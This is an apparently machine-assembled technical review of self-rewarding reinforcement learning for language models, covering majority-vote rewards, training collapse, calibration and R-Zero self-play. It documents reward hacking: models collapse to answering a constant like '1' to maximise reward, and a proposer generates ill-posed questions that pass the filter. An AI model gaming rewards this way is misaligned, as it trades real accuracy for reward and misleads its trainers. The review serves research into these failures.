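He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all such rewards, but in their own experiments, training with self-certainty and a divergence penalty did not collapse. It didn't improve the model much either, so it may have been stable only because the reward had little effect.

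The starting model also mattered. Under majority-vote training, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size, already trained on worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable throughout the run. Training on worked solutions first also helped Llama, whose scores rose before eventually collapsing.

Larger models did not stay stable for longer. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than its 1.7B counterpart, and an 8B model related to Llama collapsed about 40 steps before a 3B one. Zuo and colleagues had found that larger models ended with higher scores, and argued that their votes are more accurate. Both results can be true, because a more capable model may gain more from its votes early on and also start giving the constant answer sooner.

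He and colleagues use this fragility to choose which model to train. They count the training steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. Their definition of a correct reward compares it with the reward based on the gold label, although they say the test needs no gold labels.

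### Why small sets of questions are safer

Collapse is much less common when the model trains repeatedly on a few problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to raise its reward without getting more answers right. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starting points and found the same difference each time.

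The model saw each of the 32 questions in the smallest set 600 times. It soon agreed with itself on all of them, which left it nothing more to learn, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average and all the rewards were equal. Shafayat and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the stability they saw when training on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. With a large set, by contrast, the model keeps meeting new questions on which it still disagrees with itself, and training increasingly favors a single answer that earns the reward on all of them.

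He and colleagues also found that the model changed less overall. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. They argue that the model memorised answers to particular questions without changing how it approached the rest.

This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such large gains and no collapse in their main experiments, since their competition sets were small. Training was also stable in the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, where the model settled on its errors and stopped changing, so stability does not make the answers more reliable.

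### Safeguards and the constant answer

A useful test of any proposed safeguard is whether it prevents a model that always answers 1 from earning the full reward. Several safeguards can improve the labels early in training but fail this test.

Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, asks each question in two wordings and also rewards answers that match the majority answer to the other wording. This should expose errors that depend on how the question is phrased. But a model that answers 1 to every question still earns this reward, because it gives the same answer to both wordings.

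Zhang and colleagues designed their method, CoVo, with this kind of cheating in mind. They point out that answering 0 to every problem would deceive a majority vote, and so they also look at the reasoning. CoVo splits each solution into steps and calculates, after each step, how probable the model finds every final answer that appeared in the group. A solution's consistency, C, is the share of steps at which its own answer is the most probable. Its volatility, V, is the position of the last step at which another answer was ahead, as a fraction of the whole. Correct solutions tended to settle on their answer earlier and waver less. For the G solutions that share an answer, the reward is

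r = (1/G) ‖Σ Cᵢ (cos Vᵢ, sin Vᵢ)‖,

plus a curiosity bonus for less predictable steps.

CoVo's results are close to those of ordinary majority voting. On MATH-500, CoVo raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.0% to 51.2%, compared with 51.0% for majority votes and 51.8% for gold labels. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with majority votes and 67.4% with gold labels, so CoVo's lead over majority votes was two questions out of 500.

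The formula is also less strict than its description suggests. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, it cancels out, so a group that wavers until late in the reasoning is not penalized. If every solution gives the answer 0, there is no rival answer, so consistency is perfect and volatility is zero. The constant answer therefore earns the full consistency reward, and only the curiosity bonus might discourage it.

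*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, COMPASS, which weights each solution's vote by how steady the model's confidence was. The weight is exp(−s), where s is the standard deviation, across the solution, of the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, s can hardly exceed 0.5, and the weights range from about 0.61 to 1. A weighted vote can therefore overturn a majority of six to four in an extreme case, but never one of seven to three. A solution in which the model is equally unsure at every token also gets the full weight, because the gap never varies. COMPASS also rewards decisive steps, and Xing and colleagues report consistent gains from it, but its answer reward is still highest when all solutions give the same answer.

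Other methods try to learn from more than the majority answer. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), majority voting discards useful information in the minority answers, one of which may be correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. Its method accepts a majority answer as a positive label only under strict consensus, and uses negative labels to rule out some of the alternatives. It can still accept a wrong answer if a large majority agrees on it.

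Fixing the labels in advance passes the test. Shafayat and colleagues took one majority vote from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every problem, stored the results and trained the model against them. Always answering 1 then earns a reward only on problems where the original majority answer was 1. Training was much more stable than with changing labels, and accuracy was comparable. This narrows the claim by He and colleagues that collapse is unavoidable, since a constant answer can earn full reward only if the labels change along with the model's answers. But training on stored labels keeps rewarding every mistake in the original vote.

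Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected without gold labels by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most. The model went through these problems three times without collapsing and performed about as well on the held-out tests as a model trained with gold labels on all of DAPO. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems didn't cause collapse either. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training could still end in collapse. The method also avoids the questions on which the model is most uncertain, although resolving uncertainty was supposed to be the source of learning.

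Their simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out tests, so gold labels for 1% of DAPO were enough to find a good stopping point. Those labels are still an outside check, even though the model never trains on them.

None of these remedies lets a trainer identify beforehand which majorities to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle to designing better methods.

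### What happens to calibration

The training curves measure calibration indirectly. If the share of votes for the leading answer counts as the model's confidence in it, then the average majority-vote reward is the model's average confidence, which should match the accuracy of the leading answers. He and colleagues tracked both reward and accuracy. In their run on 32 problems with wrong majorities, the reward approached 1 while none of the leading answers was correct, which is nearly the worst possible calibration. On the full DAPO set, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Even in the stable run on 32 ordinary problems, the reward approached 1, so the model ended up overconfident unless every answer was right.

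Three of the four confidence rewards that He and colleagues measured correlated more strongly with correctness when solutions were sampled more randomly during training. But a correlation can't establish that a model's confidence is calibrated. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its correct answers and 95% to its wrong ones has a perfect correlation between confidence and correctness, yet its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

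Majority-vote training also removes a split vote's warning that an answer may be wrong. Once the model's samples all agree, its wrong answers look the same as its right ones, and drawing more samples will not reveal the difference.

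## Why a model's own majority answer can teach it, and when it cannot

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can make later votes more accurate, even though the vote adds no information from outside the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that the majority answer over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 66.4% of MATH-500 before majority-vote training and on 85.2% afterwards. Sharpening alone could not have caused this gain, because it makes the model give its existing majority answers more often without changing them.

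Two groups of researchers explain the effect of these votes differently. Bingxiang He and colleagues study one question at a time and conclude that training strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang study the whole batch used for each update and argue that the other questions in it can outweigh a wrong label. The disagreement matters most when the majority is wrong.

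### One question at a time

Suppose a model gives its majority answer to a question with probability p, and training changes this to q. The average majority-vote reward is then q, from which the trainer subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The best q is the one that maximises

q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

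q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

A fully optimised update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is the central calculation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. With β = 1, the factor is 2.72. A 60% majority has odds of 1.5, so one update raises it to 80%, a second to 92% and a third to 97%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is, the model's accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 97%. If it isn't, the chance of a right answer falls from at most 40% to about 3%.

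He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Without the second condition, the probability could rise at every step and still level off below 1. With fully optimised updates and β = 1, each update eventually shrinks the gap between the probability and 1 to about 37% of its previous size. Real updates cover only part of the distance to the optimum, so convergence takes longer.

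The proof also measures the penalty from the latest version of the model, so each update can move the model further from the original. If the trainer always measured it from the original model, the 60% majority would stop growing at 80%. This hardly matters in practice because trainers use such small penalties. At the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, a single full optimisation would multiply the majority answer's odds by e^1000.

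To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, using a vote over 1,024 solutions at every step. The leading answer began with between 7% and 15% of the probability, so it was the most common answer but far from a majority. On all four problems, the same answer led for all 50 steps and ended with at least 98.5% of the probability.

A model's most probable answer can lose a vote by chance, especially when there are few samples. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, B wins outright in about 17% of eight-sample votes and about 4% of 64-sample votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these chance errors from cases where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the chance errors. If B is the right answer, the vote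 rewards it only when such an error occurs, so taking more samples makes the vote reward it less often.

Training on a question can favour wrong answers even when most of the rewards are correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a verifier that makes mistakes, and finds that the outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that earn the reward minus the share of wrong answers that earn it. Wrong answers die out when J is positive, though errors in the reward slow this down, and they take over when J is negative. In the earlier lucky-hits example, three-quarters of the rewards were correct, but five of the 29 wrong solutions earned the reward and none of the right ones did, so J was 0 − 5/29, or −0.17. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, no correct answer earns the reward, so J cannot be positive.

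### Training on single problems

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. They rewarded average log-probability instead of agreement with a vote, so these runs test sharpening in general more than the theorem itself. Before and after training, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always taking the most probable next token.

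Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only three of the 25 runs. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. In two of the three, the greedy answer went from wrong to right. The solution with the highest reward in those two runs was usually correct, so the reward favored a different answer from the greedy one. In the third run, the highest-reward solution alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer went from right to wrong.

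The next result is harder to explain by looking at one question at a time. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each one alone. They then tested it on the two problems, not among these six, that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs. Both went from wrong to right again, even though the reward in training had mostly favoured wrong solutions.

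He and colleagues explain that sharpening carries over from one problem to another, and helps wherever the model already has more confidence in the right answer. But they tested only two problems, both already known to be correctable by sharpening. Their result shows that training on a wrongly rewarded problem can improve the answer to another, but not how often this happens. The earlier run on 32 wrong majorities doesn't show how often either, and because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, its gains may not have come from the votes.

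### Many questions in one update

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update computed from one question also changes its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues found that on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small update computed from a question changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update of the same size computed from a different question did.

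An ordinary training step adds up the contributions of all the questions in a batch. With 64 to 128 questions in the batch, a question's own contribution accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on a small Llama model with a batch of 64. A wrong label therefore has little influence on the model's output for that question.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Learning from other questions had almost exactly the same effect as it would have had with gold labels.

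Whether the batch as a whole teaches the right thing depends on how the errors add up. For each question, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the model. Adding these lists over the batch gives the update. Let G_gold be the update from gold labels and G_vote the update from majority votes on the same solutions. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

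G_vote = (1 − s) G_gold + M.

The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. M is the misdirection, which lies at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage works much like a lower learning rate, because the model moves a shorter distance in the same direction. Misdirection teaches it something else. If m is the length of M divided by the length of G_gold, the cosine between the two updates is

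(1 − s)/√((1 − s)² + m²).

A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposed.

Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit in a common, correct direction, and 30 of them have wrong labels that each add a sideways error of five units. If the 30 errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and add up to about 5 × √30, or 27, against a signal of 100. The cosine between the total and the correct direction is then 0.96. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the errors add up to about 274 against a signal of 10,000, and the cosine is above 0.999. But if the original 30 errors all point the same way, they add up to 150 against a signal of 100, and the cosine is 0.55. A larger batch doesn't help in that case, because the errors grow as fast as the signal.

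In general, as the batch grows, m approaches

ε (a/b) √(ρₑ/ρ_g),

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, a and b are the typical sizes of an error and of a gold gradient, and ρₑ and ρ_g are the average alignments between pairs of errors and between pairs of gold gradients. If ρₑ is zero, the misdirection disappears in a large enough batch, whatever the error rate.

### How close votes come to gold labels

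To measure this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every solution, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same solutions. They couldn't simply look for a cosine of 1, because even two gold-label updates from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. They therefore divided the questions into halves and corrected for the variation between them:

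corrected cosine = cos(vote, gold) / √(cos(gold, gold) × cos(vote, vote)),

where each cosine on the right compares one half with the other. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values are 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives a result of about 1.00. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013. (The estimate can exceed 1 through sampling error, though a true cosine cannot.) In a very large batch, then, majority votes and gold labels would have moved these untrained models in nearly the same direction.

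In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues varied the kind of error. They reversed some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as right.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
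| Flips by the length rule | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by the length rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 8% | 1.00 |
| Vote for the most confident answer | 23% | 0.98 |
| Reward for the answer of one randomly chosen solution | 19% | 0.96 |

Random flips shorten the average update without changing its direction. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its average value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The trainer subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ε, so at a 20% error rate the average update is 60% as long as the gold update. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same result for any verifier whose errors are random. The signal is multiplied by one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which is J again. The paper calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response that a model can learn to produce,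 such as its format or a keyword. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) sorts systematic errors by their effect on training, which ranges from slowing it to ruining it.

Majority voting's low error rate doesn't explain its good result, since the length rule had a similar error rate and did visible harm. Across pairs of questions, the vote's errors were about as unrelated to each other as the gradients from a purely random reward. Rewards that favour the same kind of answer on every question did worse. A self-certainty reward, adjusted for solution length, had a corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

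These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's solutions were all right or all wrong, because gold labels then give every solution the same reward and produce no gradient. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 questions. On some of these, the model was presumably wrong every time and the votes still rewarded one of its mistakes. Including all 256 left the corrected cosine near 1 (0.985), but raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the gold update. The cancellation still works in principle, but it works less well in a batch of 256 than the main figures suggest.

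### Two training runs

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once on majority votes and once on gold labels, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the update from majority votes still contained 98% of the update from gold labels and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

Wilson and colleagues then tested the vote-trained model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of them absent from the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. By step 20, it was correct on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. When they compared two halves of the same set of samples, only 7% changed from wrong to right. Three problems changed from right to wrong during training. Since the model never trained on these questions, the corrections must have come from training on other problems. But they did not train a matching model on random rewards, which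 might have corrected some of them too.

The two explanations conflict here. The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, which was true when He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time. In a batch, training on other questions can change that answer because all the questions update the same parameters. The theorem is still valid given its assumption, but the assumption may not hold for batch training.

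The model still learned more from gold labels. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from gold labels. But the accuracy of the majority over 64 samples, which sharpening alone can't improve, rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Doubling the batch did not clearly close an earlier version of this gap, so misdirection within single steps probably doesn't explain it.

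Some of the gap may come from errors that accumulate over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates. If that alignment stayed constant, the part the errors share would make up most of the accumulated error after about 34 steps, but the accumulated error would still be much smaller than the accumulated gold signal.

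The evidence from training is thin. The researchers measured gradients in five models but trained only one, from a family that benefits even from spurious rewards. They did two runs for each kind of reward. At step 10, when they could compare the runs, the gold reward's lead in single-answer accuracy was only about twice the difference between two runs with the same reward. Even the gold updates agreed unusually poorly with one another at that step, and nobody has found out why. The main results stop at step 20, whereas the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues observed came after 400 steps or more.

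### How unrelated errors become shared

Collapse is also a problem for the single-question theorem, which He and colleagues offer to explain it. The theorem assumes that the model's majority answers stay the same during training, so a fully sharpened model should be about as accurate as its original majority answers. But a model that answers 1 to every question no longer gives most of those answers.

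One of their own tests had a similar result. They collected eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, computed the majority votes once and used them for 1,024 updates. The reward rose to its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Sharpening the model's answers to the training questions would not by itself make it fail every problem in those sets.

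The batch explanation accounts for collapse more naturally. Errors that differ from question to question cancel out, but a preference for the answer 1 produces the same error on every question where 1 is wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) observed this collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 to nearly every question. Its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions for which 1 was correct, while the reward kept rising. The paper proposes leaving the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that the reward can't directly make any particular answer more common. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct labels.

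Errors that start out unrelated can therefore become shared during training. Once an answer becomes slightly more common across many questions, it wins more majority votes, and each win makes it more common everywhere. Wilson and colleagues found unrelated errors at the checkpoints they examined, but their runs were too short to show whether the errors would have stayed unrelated.

This also helps reconcile two findings about labels fixed in advance. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's solutions with the original model's majority answers. These older labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (right on 33% of questions against 35%) but produced only 63% of the gold update. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on stored votes was more stable than training on fresh ones and about as effective. A model may learn more slowly at each step from stored labels but still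 do better over a long run, because its latest habits can't affect the labels.

### Do wrong answers coincide?

A "shared" error can mean three things. A model can give the same wrong answer each time it attempts a question, several models can make the same mistake, or one mistake can recur across many questions. Most measurements concern repeated attempts or several models, but whether errors cancel within a batch depends on whether they recur across questions.

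Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied repeated attempts by Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model can answer directly or after a written chain of reasoning, with no change to its parameters. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If six samples are wrong, and four give the same answer while the other two differ from it and from each other, this probability is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

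Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, from 0.14 to 0.26 on the AIME and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so even random wrong guesses would coincide a third of the time. Reasoning also makes a model wrong less often, so the probabilities for the two modes are based on different sets of questions. When Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes had produced at least two errors, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

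Reasoning makes errors coincide, which could make voting more dangerous, but it also makes errors rarer. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight samples captured about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. Giving more weight to confident samples did not do significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

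When errors coincide, training gets fewer lucky hits, because fewer wrong answers differ from the majority, and a wrong majority starts with a bigger lead. Stronger reasoning models should therefore have fewer questions on which the vote is wrong, but those questions should be harder to correct by voting. Althoubi did not train any models on the votes, so this remains a prediction.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a wrong answer is the most common one on the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question from two small models that don't use long reasoning. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. For example, voting lowers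 the chance of a right answer by nearly 30 points if the right answer has 30% of the probability and a wrong one has 45%, but raises it by nearly 55 points if the right answer leads with 45%.

High agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. On the questions with the most agreement, the Qwen model's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. The Llama model's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on its questions with the least agreement, and Bahuguna could not find a reason for this. These models score not far above the 25% that guessing would give, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. For models like these, complete sharpening would raise accuracy by only three or four points on average and make the right answer almost unreachable on most questions.

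Asking several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, they typically chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

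*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), by Kaihua Ding, reports a smaller comparison in which GPT-4.1 and a Claude model sometimes gave the same wrong answers to GPQA questions, each with high confidence. The comparison covers only the 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the overlap was not statistically significant. Another of Ding's tests, which Althoubi describes, is more relevant to errors that recur across questions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. A preference for the third option, for example, would cause the same kind of error on many questions, much as the length rule did.

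### Misconceptions and repeated questions

Under both explanations, learning from majority answers should work poorly when a model has a widespread misconception. Suppose a model tends to assume that heavier objects fall faster, and the training set has 200 mechanics questions where this matters. On many of them, the answer that follows from the assumption will win the vote, and sharpening will make it more probable. The errors also won't cancel, because the same faulty step is rewarded each time and they point in a similar direction. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect gold labels to have their largest advantage in fields with common misconceptions, though they did not test such a field.

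The explanations lead to different predictions about an isolated mistake, such as a wrong boiling point for one compound. Judging by that question alone, we would expect training to entrench the mistake. But a single wrong label should have little effect in a whole batch, and learning from the other questions might even correct the mistake. The evidence so far gives some support to both predictions, since 13 of the 66 wrong majorities became right and 53 did not. Those were mathematics problems, where a better method learned on one problem can help with another, but knowing more chemistry may not supply a missing boiling point.

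If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it learns nothing from that question with either majority votes or gold labels, because all its solutions get the same reward. Gold labels therefore have an advantage only if the model finds the right answer at least occasionally.

Repetition makes wrong labels more harmful. A question's own contribution is tiny in one large batch, but if the model trains on the question hundreds of times and the vote keeps choosing the same wrong answer, the contributions add up in a similar direction. Small batches strengthen the effect. With eight questions in a batch, a question's share of the change in its own output rose to between 3% and 10% on the Qwen3 models. In the most extreme case, the single-problem runs, the model trained on one question 100 times and nearly always ended up with its original answer.

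The two groups therefore recommend opposite kinds of training set. He and colleagues recommend small sets because a model trained on them doesn't collapse. Such a model is less likely to find a single answer that wins every vote. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions so that errors don't accumulate, since a model trained on a large set is less likely to memorise individual mistakes.

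A trainer could in principle find out which danger is greater by measuring how closely the errors on a given set of questions align in direction. But each error is the difference between the update from the majority vote and the update from the gold label, so measuring it requires gold labels for at least a sample of the questions.

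## Training language models to seek what they are unsure of

Majority-vote and confidence rewards train a language model to become certain. Some researchers have instead rewarded the model for finding questions, searches or lines of reasoning where it is still unsure, much as agents in games are rewarded for exploring. A game automatically shows the agent the next image, but with text the designers have to decide where the answer comes from.

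### A proposer and a solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model. One copy, the proposer, learns to write mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them. Nobody gives them any questions or answers. Each round has three stages:

1. The solver stays fixed and answers each of the proposer's questions ten times. The more evenly its answers split, the more reward the proposer gets.
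2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label.
3. The proposer stays fixed while the solver trains to match these labels.

If p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

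r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 at 50% agreement, 0.5 at 75% and 0 at 100%. It also falls when the answers scatter, to 0.4 if the most common one has only 20%. Huang and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", but no correct answer enters the calculation. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses the reward, more accurately calls p a vote share.

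A question therefore earns the proposer no reward if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, and the filter would discard it anyway. The system does select questions the solver is unsure about, but it chooses the answer by a vote, and an even split gives very little evidence about which answer is right.

Huang and colleagues defend the reward with an earlier result that the solver's distance from the best policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant. This bound is largest at p = ½, so the solver should have the most to learn there. But "best" here means earning the most reward, so if the label is wrong, the best policy gives the wrong answer.

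### Higher scores, worse labels

Huang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Base through four rounds. They checked how many of the system's labels were correct by comparing samples with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven maths benchmarks | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | | 79% | 69% | 63% | |
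| Correct labels, according to Gemini | | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised the average by 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the trained one, so seeking uncertainty seems to have helped. Over three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.5 points, and two OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama, gained 2.7 and 2.1. The 4B model also improved on general reasoning, by 7.54 points according to the abstract but by 4.8 points (from 26.3% to 31.2%) according to the detailed results.

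Meanwhile, the accuracy of the labels fell steeply according to both judges, although they differ by 14 points in the third round, so the exact figures are uncertain. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of the first-round questions right but only 47% of the third-round ones. As the proposer got better at what its reward encouraged, the solver's vote became less reliable.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the fall in the fourth round. The 4B model still improved in a round where 48.8% of the labels were correct, while a 0.6B model got worse in a round where 53.4% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models lose diversity and amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. Results were worse when a single model both wrote and solved the questions. The share of its labels that were correct dropped from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in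 the third, and its score fell after the first round.

The gains on poor labels could come from errors that cancel within a batch, but they could also come from the tendency of Qwen models to improve even with random rewards. Huang and colleagues tried removing the proposer's training, the filter and the repetition penalty, but these tests don't show how much the vote contributed.

### Questions with no right answer

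The solver's answers may split because a question is hard or because it is bad. Suppose the proposer writes "Choose 1 or 2", and the solver picks each half the time. Ten samples usually don't split exactly five to five, but the average reward is about 0.75, and the question passes the filter 89% of the time. Whichever number wins the vote then counts as correct. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the proposer can create it at will, like an agent with the remote control for a noisy television.

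*Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that badly posed questions do come to outnumber valid ones. Its researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.64% were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions, since the solver's answers to these should rarely agree. But the filter also removes questions on which the solver's answers mostly agree, and those are probably more often well posed.

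The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions, but in one the researchers had repaired the 507 invalid ones. They conclude that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. If so, part of the drop from 59% to 47% may also have occurred because later questions were impossible, not harder. The proposer can also avoid much of the repetition penalty, which compares wording, by asking the same mathematical question in different words.

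A better proposer might not help. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several dominant strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Each solver's most common answer counts once, and the reward is the entropy of the three answers divided by its maximum. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. This can reveal a question on which one model is confidently wrong, provided another model disagrees. However, two of the solvers are the same Qwen model sampled with different amounts of randomness, so only the third, a Llama model, has a different training history.

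Their solver averaged 45.7% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 44.4% for a solver from R-Zero's first round. But the new reward was introduced in an additional round of proposer training, and the comparison doesn't include a second round with the ordinary reward, so some of the 1.34-point gain may come from the extra round. The labels still come from a majority vote.

### Rewarding useful searches

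A search engine gives the model information from outside itself. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train a model to search, using a reward based on how the retrieved text changes its beliefs. For each search, they sample twelve answers with only the question and twelve with the question and the retrieved documents. A separate language model compares pairs of answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives a distribution over meanings. The entropy of this distribution is called semantic entropy.

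Hu and colleagues define the information gain from a search as the drop in semantic entropy, and they note that this quantity can be positive when the model becomes confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, and after reading a misleading document it gives the right answer only 5% of the time. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29, so a reward for lower entropy would credit the model with a gain of 0.68 bits for being misled.

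They therefore train on a different quantity,

r = log p(c* | question and documents) − log p(c* | question),

where c* is the group of answers that match the gold answer. In the example, with logarithms to base 2, this reward is −3. The total reward is 1 for a final answer that exactly matches the gold answer, plus 0.6 times the average of r over the searches. Hu and colleagues stress that nobody has to label individual searches, which is true, but somebody does have to supply the correct answer to every training question. The reward is not intrinsic.

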